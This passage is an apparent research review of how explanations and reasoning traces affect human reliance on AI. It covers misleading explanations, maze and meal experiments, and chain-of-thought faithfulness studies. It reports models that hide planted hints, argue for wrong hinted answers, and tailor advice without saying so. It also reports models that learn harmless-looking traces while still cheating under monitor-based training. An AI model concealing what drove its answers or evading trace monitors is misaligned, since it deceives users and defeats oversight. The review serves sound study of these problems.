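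A misleading explanation can be more dangerous than an empty one because it can pass a technical check. Suppose a lender's model uses race, which is closely linked to postcode in its data. An explanation that mentions only postcode could predict nearly all of the model's decisions and look harmless. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) worked out when such explanations can exist, generated some, and showed in a study with domain experts that these explanations could manipulate trust in a model.

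### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, varied when people saw a simulated AI's advice. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

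Two simple designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once. Three "cognitive forcing" designs, which aimed to make people think for themselves, delayed them. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, decide first and then revise their answer, or wait 30 seconds. The results for finding the main source of carbohydrates were:

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
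| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the advice more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion. People would still have done better with no AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. The near tie across all meals also implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, with people getting roughly 67% of those meals right, compared with 72% under the simple designs.

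People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the designs they liked and trusted more tended to produce worse answers when the AI was wrong. A company that designs its chatbot to please users could therefore easily remove the features that protect them. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thought. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, an increase that may be due to chance.

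The experiment can't show whether explanations help, because everyone who had an AI also saw its explanations. But it does show that the same explanation can be more or less harmful depending on when people see it.

### When checking is cheap

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they gain from a right answer, and accept the advice unchecked when checking isn't worth it. On this account, explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

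They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it recommended. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are tedious to solve, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right ...") contained the same information but were laborious to follow, and worked no better than no explanation. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the most obvious display, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw it.

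The account is easier to follow with numbers. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the chance that the AI is right, h the chance that the person is right without help, s the cost of solving the maze and k the cost of checking the explanation. If checking always reveals whether the AI is right, and the person solves the maze alone when it is wrong, the three strategies are worth:

accept = pV
solve alone = hV − s
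check first = [p + (1 − p)h]V − k − (1 − p)s

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person is right 95% of the time. In a hard maze, solving takes 30 cents' worth of effort, checking a highlighted path takes 5, and checking written directions takes 20. In an easy maze, solving and checking each take 5.

| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check first |
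|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 80 | 65 | 88 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 80 | 65 | 73 |
| The same, right answer worth 200 cents | 160 | 160 | 172 |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 80 | 90 | 93 |

In a hard maze with no explanation, accepting the AI's answer without checking it (80) is better than solving the maze alone (65). Highlighting the path makes it best to check the answer, but written directions do so only if the reward rises. In an easy maze, people are better off solving it themselves even without an explanation, so highlighting the path prevents few errors.

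Checking beats accepting when

k < (1 − p)(hV − s)

which is 13 cents for the hard maze. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the limit would fall to 1.3 cents. As an AI improves, it becomes reasonable to check it less, and a display has to be easier to use before anyone bothers with it. Higher stakes push the other way.

The maze experiments tested explanations under favorable conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately gave the AI perfect explanations, so every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Real explanations often support a wrong answer without any visible fault, and checking them may then leave a person confident and mistaken.

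### Whether the answer has to be checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this pattern. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with reviews and logic questions, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. By improvement they mean that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

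The kind of explanation shown matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names the town, the reader can check the answer at a glance. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

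Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did in five, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. The pair also beat either alone in three of the other 24, but only did as well as people who saw recommendations and confidence without explanations. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification.

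Most of the experiments on reviews, logic questions and mazes fit Fok and Weld's thesis. Readers can't confirm that a review is positive from highlights alone, and refuting an argument for a wrong exam answer takes about as much thought as solving the question. The book reviews fit less well, since people shown highlights accepted fewer errors, but that may be because the mistakes were easy to spot and feedback was constant. The written maze directions show that checking has to be easy as well as possible, which Fok and Weld accept, since they treat verifiability as a matter of degree.

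The thesis explains the apartment experiments less well. A formula doesn't reveal what an apartment is worth, so the thesis correctly predicts that seeing the formula won't help. But it doesn't explain why seeing it would hurt, since distraction is a separate problem.

The meal experiment raises the most serious difficulty. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone could compare the list with the photograph and notice, for example, that the bread was missing. Without an AI, people found the right ingredient about half the time in these cases. When the explanation appeared immediately, they found it 8% of the time. People had a fairly easy way to check the AI and mostly didn't use it until the design made them pause. An explanation that people can check may be necessary for better decisions, but it isn't sufficient.

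The experiments with empty and misleading explanations didn't test whether explanations help people verify a single decision. Nobody could verify which lunch was correct, and the domain experts were judging whether to trust a whole model. The data scientists' tools are also for examining models. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and think explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits, but the practitioners who did worse with their tools are a reason for caution there too.

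If the thesis is right, faithfulness matters less to the bookkeeper than to the plumber. A chatbot that links to the new city's official rent figures helps her check its estimate of her living costs, even if the link played no part in the estimate. But she can't use any link to verify that she should move. The plumber needs a faithful explanation because he is contesting what the lender's model did.

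### Why trust ratings are a poor measure

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than planting errors and counting how many they catch. But trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A person may trust a chatbot because it tends to agree with her, or distrust one and use it anyway because she has no alternative.

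In these experiments, people's ratings of an AI could be a poor guide to how they used it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-fact version, but they followed the predictions no more closely. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice about the source of carbohydrates, but no more likely to follow its right advice. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

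How an explanation looks can also distort people's judgment of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. So when people's trust rises, they may have found good evidence or may only be responding to a display that looks sensible.

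Measuring behaviour is also difficult, because the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges people by how things turn out. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that recommends approving two identical loan applications, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer was right to rely on the AI the first time and wrong the second, although nothing distinguished the two cases. They would instead ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she could know. This suits advice such as the bookkeeper's, where nobody may ever learn the right answer, but it requires researchers to estimate how good the person and the AI each are at the task.

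### What has changed since

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Newer experiments increasingly separate real reliance from coincidence. If the bookkeeper already thought she should move and the chatbot agrees, her moving is no evidence that she relied on it. About half of the reviewed experiments therefore use two measures that start from a person's own first answer:

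- When she was wrong and the AI was right, how often did she switch to its answer?
- When she was right and the AI was wrong, how often did she stick to her own?

Suppose someone starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 15 of them. She scores 75% on the first measure. She also starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 4, so she scores 40% on the second. An explanation that only makes her more likely to agree with the AI will raise the first score and lower the second, whereas a useful one should raise at least one score without lowering the other.

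The newer results are mixed, and they don't show that the older kinds of explanation work. Raees and Papangelis list forcing designs and second opinions among the methods that helped. Under the reviewed conditions, they found no effect from explanations that cite similar examples or important features, or from showing the AI's uncertainty. Harder tasks made reliance worse, which fits the cost-benefit account if the explanations didn't make checking easier.

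Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, but often on tasks in which the participants had no stake. Twenty also had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. The two measures require this, but answering first was one of the forcing designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, and showing people the apartment formula did no harm when they made their own estimates first. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong advice from a chatbot, which usually answers before the user has worked out an answer.

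## The planted hint: whether a model's stated reasoning reports what moved its answer

In most of those experiments, researchers or separate software produced the explanations. A chatbot that shows a reasoning trace writes its own, and users may take it as an account of what led to the answer. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether they should by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the trace mentioned it. The idea came from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023).

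### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say C.
3. If the answer changes to C, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the new trace mentions the hint.

The result is a mention rate:

mention rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

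If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces, its mention rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there was no influence to report.

Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others should have worried an honest test-taker, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Anthropic compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then seeing whether she mentions the note when explaining her choice.

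The two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, usually didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer. The combined figures for all potentially harmful hints come from a report by the news site The Decoder.

| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 25% | 39% |
| Potentially harmful types | 20% | 29% |
| Unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Traces that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. They also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

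Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer in their reasoning traces. In Anthropic's example, a model gets a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, along with a hint that the answer is fish, and writes a long argument for fish. A user who read that trace would be worse off than one who saw only the answer, because she would also have a convincing argument for a false claim.

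### What the test can't catch

The test catches only one kind of omission, where the trace leaves out a hint that the researchers planted and that changed the answer. If a hint only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, the answer doesn't change and the test records nothing.

The planted-hint test also can't detect influences that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for these by asking pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate chats. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, so something other than the arguments was influencing them to answer yes. The researchers judged 16.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs unfaithful, against 7.0% of ChatGPT-4o's and 5.3% of R1's.

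A trace can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared traces with readings from inside nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models had often settled on an answer well before the trace reached it, and kept writing what looked like deliberation. Such a trace could mention every hint and still give a false picture of how the model decided.

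Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are contrived, and that its questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer may be less able to omit the information it used.

### How newer models do

Later tests found large differences between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size poorly predicted its rate.

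R1 scored 75% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap. The scores also depend on how the traces are judged. For his main figures, Young had a Claude model judge each trace. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, raised the average to 83% and one model's score from 68% to 99%. These percentages are more useful for comparing hints or models within a study than for measuring how honest a given chatbot is.

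The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79% of the time and the professor's opinion 54% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 36%, when the hint was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. If the bookkeeper's chatbot remembers past chats, it may recommend the job partly because it did so last week, but present the recommendation as a fresh assessment.

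Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This supports giving users the trace, since someone who sees only the answer would miss most mentions of the hint.

In all these tests, the hint was part of the question. Chatbots also read people's emails, notes and browsing history through software tools, and can pick up hints there. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on requests that came with a cue about the user's preferences, such as signs that the user was politically liberal. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. Among the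 answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how many had reasoning traces that stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points to 77. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email chain, than when a summary spelled it out. To see how often a user would get tailored advice without being told, Gema and colleagues calculated

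unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace says so)

If a model follows the cue in half its answers and reports this in 60% of those traces, then it follows the cue without reporting it in 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). The measured share of such answers was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools, depending on the model.

Suppose the bookkeeper has connected her email, and the chatbot finds a message telling her sister she can't wait to leave town. It recommends the move, and its trace covers salary and rent. Asking the chatbot to name its sources might not help. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to name the source of everything relevant, the gap between user and tool cues narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because they became less open about cues from the user.

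### The argument that a trace is no explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude from evidence like this that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. Their argument has four premises:

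1. A faithful explanation is sound, causally relevant and complete. Its steps are correct, the answer depends on them, and it leaves out no important cause.
2. Reasoning traces often fail these conditions.
3. The failures have a lasting cause, because a network computes along many routes at once while a trace tells one story in sequence.
4. A reader can't tell from the text which traces fail.

One reasoning trace was unsound because the model wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. In a trace about the square root of 144, the step "144 = 12 × 12" was causally irrelevant, since the model still answered 12 after researchers deleted it. Turpin and colleagues found incomplete explanations when they put the correct option in the same position each time. Models came to favour that position, which lowered their accuracy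 on other questions by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned it.

The first premise sets a stricter standard than a user needs. It requires correct reasoning as well as an accurate report, so a trace that accurately reports a mistake would fail, even though that is the trace the bookkeeper would most like to see. The claim about parallel computation is plausible, though Barez and colleagues note that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. The claim implies only that a trace leaves things out, as any summary does, and Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to match the computation step for step.

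The fourth premise matters most for ordinary users. Even if nine traces in ten were faithful, a reader who couldn't pick out the unfaithful one would need some other way to check each of them. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend keeping traces because they help communication, but verifying them by other means, such as altering a step to see whether the answer changes.

### What an incomplete trace is still good for

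Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. They took traces that had failed the test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had contributed to the answers even though they didn't mention the hint. Further analysis showed that the hint affected the answer partly by changing what the model wrote in such traces.

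Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. With 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once. They take this as a sign that single traces are compressed. But someone who reads only one trace may well see no mention of the hint. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker.

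METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a stronger case for traces. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, with clues that revealed the answer. Some clues were complicated enough that the models had to work them out in writing. In 21,272 runs with these complicated clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. Another AI model that read the traces detected about 99% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, simple or complicated, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

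So a trace is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. If the bookkeeper's chatbot adds up two years of rent and moving costs in its trace, the sum probably matters to the answer, and she can check it. She can also spot intentions, such as a plan to recommend whatever she seems to want. Traces will become less informative if future models do more of their reasoning outside the text.

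But METR's result may not extend to subtle influences on advice, because copying the answer to an impossible maths problem leaves more evidence than leaning towards what someone wants to hear. Gema and colleagues had an AI model read whole conversations and score how far each answer catered to the user's preferences. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the trace added one or two points when the cue was in the user's message and made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool.

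Training can also make a model's traces less informative. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which traces revealed that models were cheating on their tasks. When the researchers used a monitor of the traces to set rewards in training, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces and kept cheating. A company that trained its models to write traces that reassure users could likewise make those traces useless for finding problems.

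### Asking the model about itself

A user who doubts a trace can ask a follow-up question, but the reply is a second self-report and may be no better than the first. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that it combined a rough estimate, something near 36 plus something near 60, with more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

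Asking a model about its trace has a similar weakness. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models do not acknowledge the influence of reasoning that appears in their own traces. Still, Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that self-reports contain some real information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, includes models interpreting themselves among six directions for the field and discusses how to validate what the models report.

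Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want to rely much more on conversation. In agentic interpretability, the model actively helps a person understand it. Over many turns, it offers clarifications without being asked and keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, as a good teacher would. The person gradually builds her own picture of how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which study the network's internal parts.

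With such a system, the bookkeeper might learn that the chatbot gives a lot of weight to salary. The system could then ask her whether the chatbot would still recommend the job if it paid €5,000 less. Kim and colleagues propose judging a person's understanding by how well she predicts the model's behaviour in new cases. This works only if someone runs the model on those cases instead of asking the model whether her predictions are right.

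Kim and colleagues write that "Models do not know why they behave as they do", and hope that person and model can work it out together. They also warn that the method depends on a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could steer the conversation away from important behaviour. They therefore consider inspective methods better suited to high-stakes safety work. One remedy they suggest is to question the model while researchers alter its internal states, and compare its account with what the alterations reveal. A chatbot user can't do that, so she would be relying on explanations that the model can tailor to what she finds convincing, with no independent evidence about how it works.

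### Reading a trace that looks complete

The bookkeeper reads a tidy trace that weighs salary, rent and her mother's health, and doesn't mention her email. How much should that reassure her? It depends on how often the model mentions such influences when they matter. Let p be the chance, before she reads the trace, that the email affected the advice, and m the model's mention rate. If the trace mentions the email only when it mattered, then

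chance that it mattered, given a silent trace = p(1 − m) ÷ (1 − pm)

Suppose she starts at 50%.

| Mention rate | Chance that the email mattered, after a silent trace |
|---|---|
| 25% | 43% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% |

With a mention rate like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in Anthropic's test, the silent trace gives her almost no evidence. At a 90% rate, it would be fairly good evidence. But she doesn't know her chatbot's rate for emails and can't learn it from the trace. She can't rely on the trace's length and fluency instead, since the traces that omitted the hint in Anthropic's test were longer than those that mentioned it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title, and compares how important the steps in a trace seem with how important they are.

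The information the trace does contain is easier to use. If it gives her new rent as €700 when the listings show €1,100, she can correct the figure and ask again, even if the trace leaves out other things. To find out whether the email affected the advice, she has to disconnect the email, ask the same question in several fresh chats, and see whether the advice changes.

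## Exam answers shown with reasoning: whether readers catch more errors

A reasoning trace that omits some of what influenced the answer may still contain a mistake that a reader can spot. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when shown a trace or some other account of the reasoning, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

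The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

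The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only R1's answers. The other groups each saw one of these as well:

- the raw reasoning trace that R1 wrote before answering
- a reasoning summary of under 250 words, which another model wrote from the trace
- a one-sided explanation, from a model with instructions to say why the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer, from a model with instructions to give both

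The summary is closest to what the largest AI companies show their users.

### What readers accepted

These are the results for every 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 106.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 121.0 |
| Summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 115.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 116.0 |
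| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 120.8 |

Correct judgments are the right answers people accepted plus the wrong answers they rejected. For the raw trace, the total is 75.0 + 46.0 = 121.0. Guessing would give 100, and people who saw only the answer did little better.

Palod and colleagues' abstract is too harsh on raw traces when it calls both traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that people accept more answers with them whether or not the answers are right. People who saw a raw trace accepted 14.6 more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. If the trace had merely persuaded them, they would have accepted more wrong answers too. The description fits the one-sided explanation better, since people who saw it also accepted 3.8 more wrong answers.

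People who saw the arguments for and against accepted 20.8 more right answers than wrong ones, and people who saw the raw trace accepted 21.0 more, although the abstract also states that only the arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. Those who saw the raw trace accepted 129 of the 200 answers. Those who saw the arguments accepted about 115, the same number as people who saw no reasoning, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

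Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so chance could explain much of this. The appendix compares each of the other displays with the one showing arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 2% of the time if the displays worked equally well). The odds were also higher with the raw trace (p = 0.139) and with the answer alone (p = 0.156), but those differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that seeing both sides helps people reject more wrong answers than seeing no explanation. Overall accuracy was better with both sides than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but in a simpler comparison the 7.3-point advantage has a range of −2.6 to 17.0 points.

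Palod and colleagues didn't test the raw trace against the answer alone, the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to show traces. If every judgment were independent, the 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The true margin is probably wider because each person made several judgments. The raw trace probably helped people recognise right answers, but there is no sign that it helped them reject wrong ones.

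### What the arguments against an answer contain

One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. The case for this answer was a short derivation. The case against it described two mistakes that someone could make but R1 hadn't: misapplying a symmetry rule, or getting a sign wrong in one step and ending up with π²/4 + 2, another of the options.

The model had instructions to object to every answer, so readers could learn something from the objections only by judging how convincing they were. The content may also have hardly mattered, and the heading's warning that the answer might be incorrect may have been enough to make people more careful. A sixth group that saw only a warning would have helped to separate these explanations. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's second choice had not significantly raised accuracy.

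Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the raw traces. This ranking is close to the reverse of what it should be, because R1 wrote the raw trace on its way to the answer, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards, from the question and the answer alone.

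When people found a raw trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. With summaries, the share of correct judgments was nearly the same in both cases, at 57% and 58%. Perhaps R1's wrong answers tended to come with more muddled traces, so readers who got lost had good reason to be suspicious. Summarizing a confused trace may remove the signs of confusion that would have warned them. Palod and colleagues didn't test this idea, but it is a reason not to assume that a more readable display is more useful.

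### Finding a mistake in a short trace

Most participants were unlikely to be able to check a step in the exam problems. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used easier problems, including school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, with about four steps of reasoning each. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats and planted one mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the results. Fifty people recruited from university classes each looked for mistakes in one problem shown in all six formats.

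A false alarm means someone reported a mistake in correct reasoning. The last column gives the share of planted mistakes where people picked out the faulty step.

| Format | Favourite of | False alarms | Mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan followed by its solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
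| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority choice among several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

People most liked the format that showed a plan and then its solution, but they located far more mistakes in the plain trace. When Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, which produced the most false alarms. A company that asked users which display helped them catch mistakes, and chose on that basis, could easily end up with a poor one.

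These percentages come from small numbers of people. The false-alarm rates for the plan and the plain trace correspond to 5 and 2 people out of 26. The gap in locating mistakes is much harder to attribute to chance. The formats also differed in length and wording, so those differences, rather than the plan itself, may have hidden the mistakes.

People did much better here than with the exam answers because they knew they were looking for a faulty step and could check each step themselves, as Fok and Weld's thesis about verification predicts. If the bookkeeper's chatbot adds up her rent and moving costs in a plain trace, she has a good chance of finding a wrong figure, but she has no such step to check if it concludes that a higher salary outweighs living further from her mother.

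### Agreeing with the answer

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning of that second kind. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

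People reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases with intact reasoning, so some apparent detections probably came from general suspicion.

Trust correlated closely with agreement, at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read intact reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. People who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. A reader's trust therefore mostly reflects whether she likes the conclusion. If the bookkeeper already wants to move, she may trust a chatbot that tells her to go, however poor its reasoning. These results don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless, because noticing a contradiction also gives them a reason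 to disagree.

The most worrying result is that readers were worst at noticing missing steps, because omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found when they checked the reasoning of six models. The planted-hint tests had already shown that traces often leave out what changed the answer. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case readers were right not to object. Omissions were also the hardest fault to detect for the models that Park and colleagues tried as checkers, so having a second model read the trace may not solve the problem.

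People also reported errors more often when the reasoning sounded less certain. They reported an error 50.4% of the time when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps", compared with 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", though they trusted the system about equally in both cases. An AI company could word its traces less confidently without revealing anything about how its models work.

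### Sources and evidence for each claim

A source gives the reader something to check outside the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, people answered general knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies (parts of a response that conflicted with each other) made them rely less on wrong ones. This is good evidence for showing sources, at least for factual questions. It also suggests that a company shouldn't hide contradictions in a model's responses, since they are a sign to readers that something is wrong.

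In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to improve two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions, with a chatbot available to answer questions about the papers. For one draft, participants used an ordinary display, which showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which split each of the chatbot's answers into separate claims and matched them with evidence from the papers. PaperTrail also listed relevant claims that the answer had left out, the kind of omission that Park and colleagues' readers tended to miss.

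Participants trusted the chatbot's model less when they used PaperTrail, giving it 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 for the ordinary display (p = 0.015). To see whether they also relied on it less, the researchers measured how much of the draft each person had kept. Leaving aside minor words such as "the", their measure was

reliance = 1 − words changed ÷ words in the longer version

Replacing 75 words of a 300-word draft with 75 others gives a score of 0.75. The average score was 0.73 with the ordinary display and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so greater distrust didn't lead people to change more of the text.

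Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft, and many complained that this was too short or that the system was slow. One said they had relied on the AI more because of the time limit. Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use. A person who suspects that a draft is wrong still needs time to find the error, and a cluttered display leaves less time for that.

However, the reliance measure can't distinguish a researcher who checked every claim and found the draft sound from one who never read it, since both would score 1. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't plant errors in the drafts, so their results can't show whether PaperTrail helped people remove false claims. They do show that a fall in trust is no better evidence of changed behaviour than a rise.

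### Checking what an agent did

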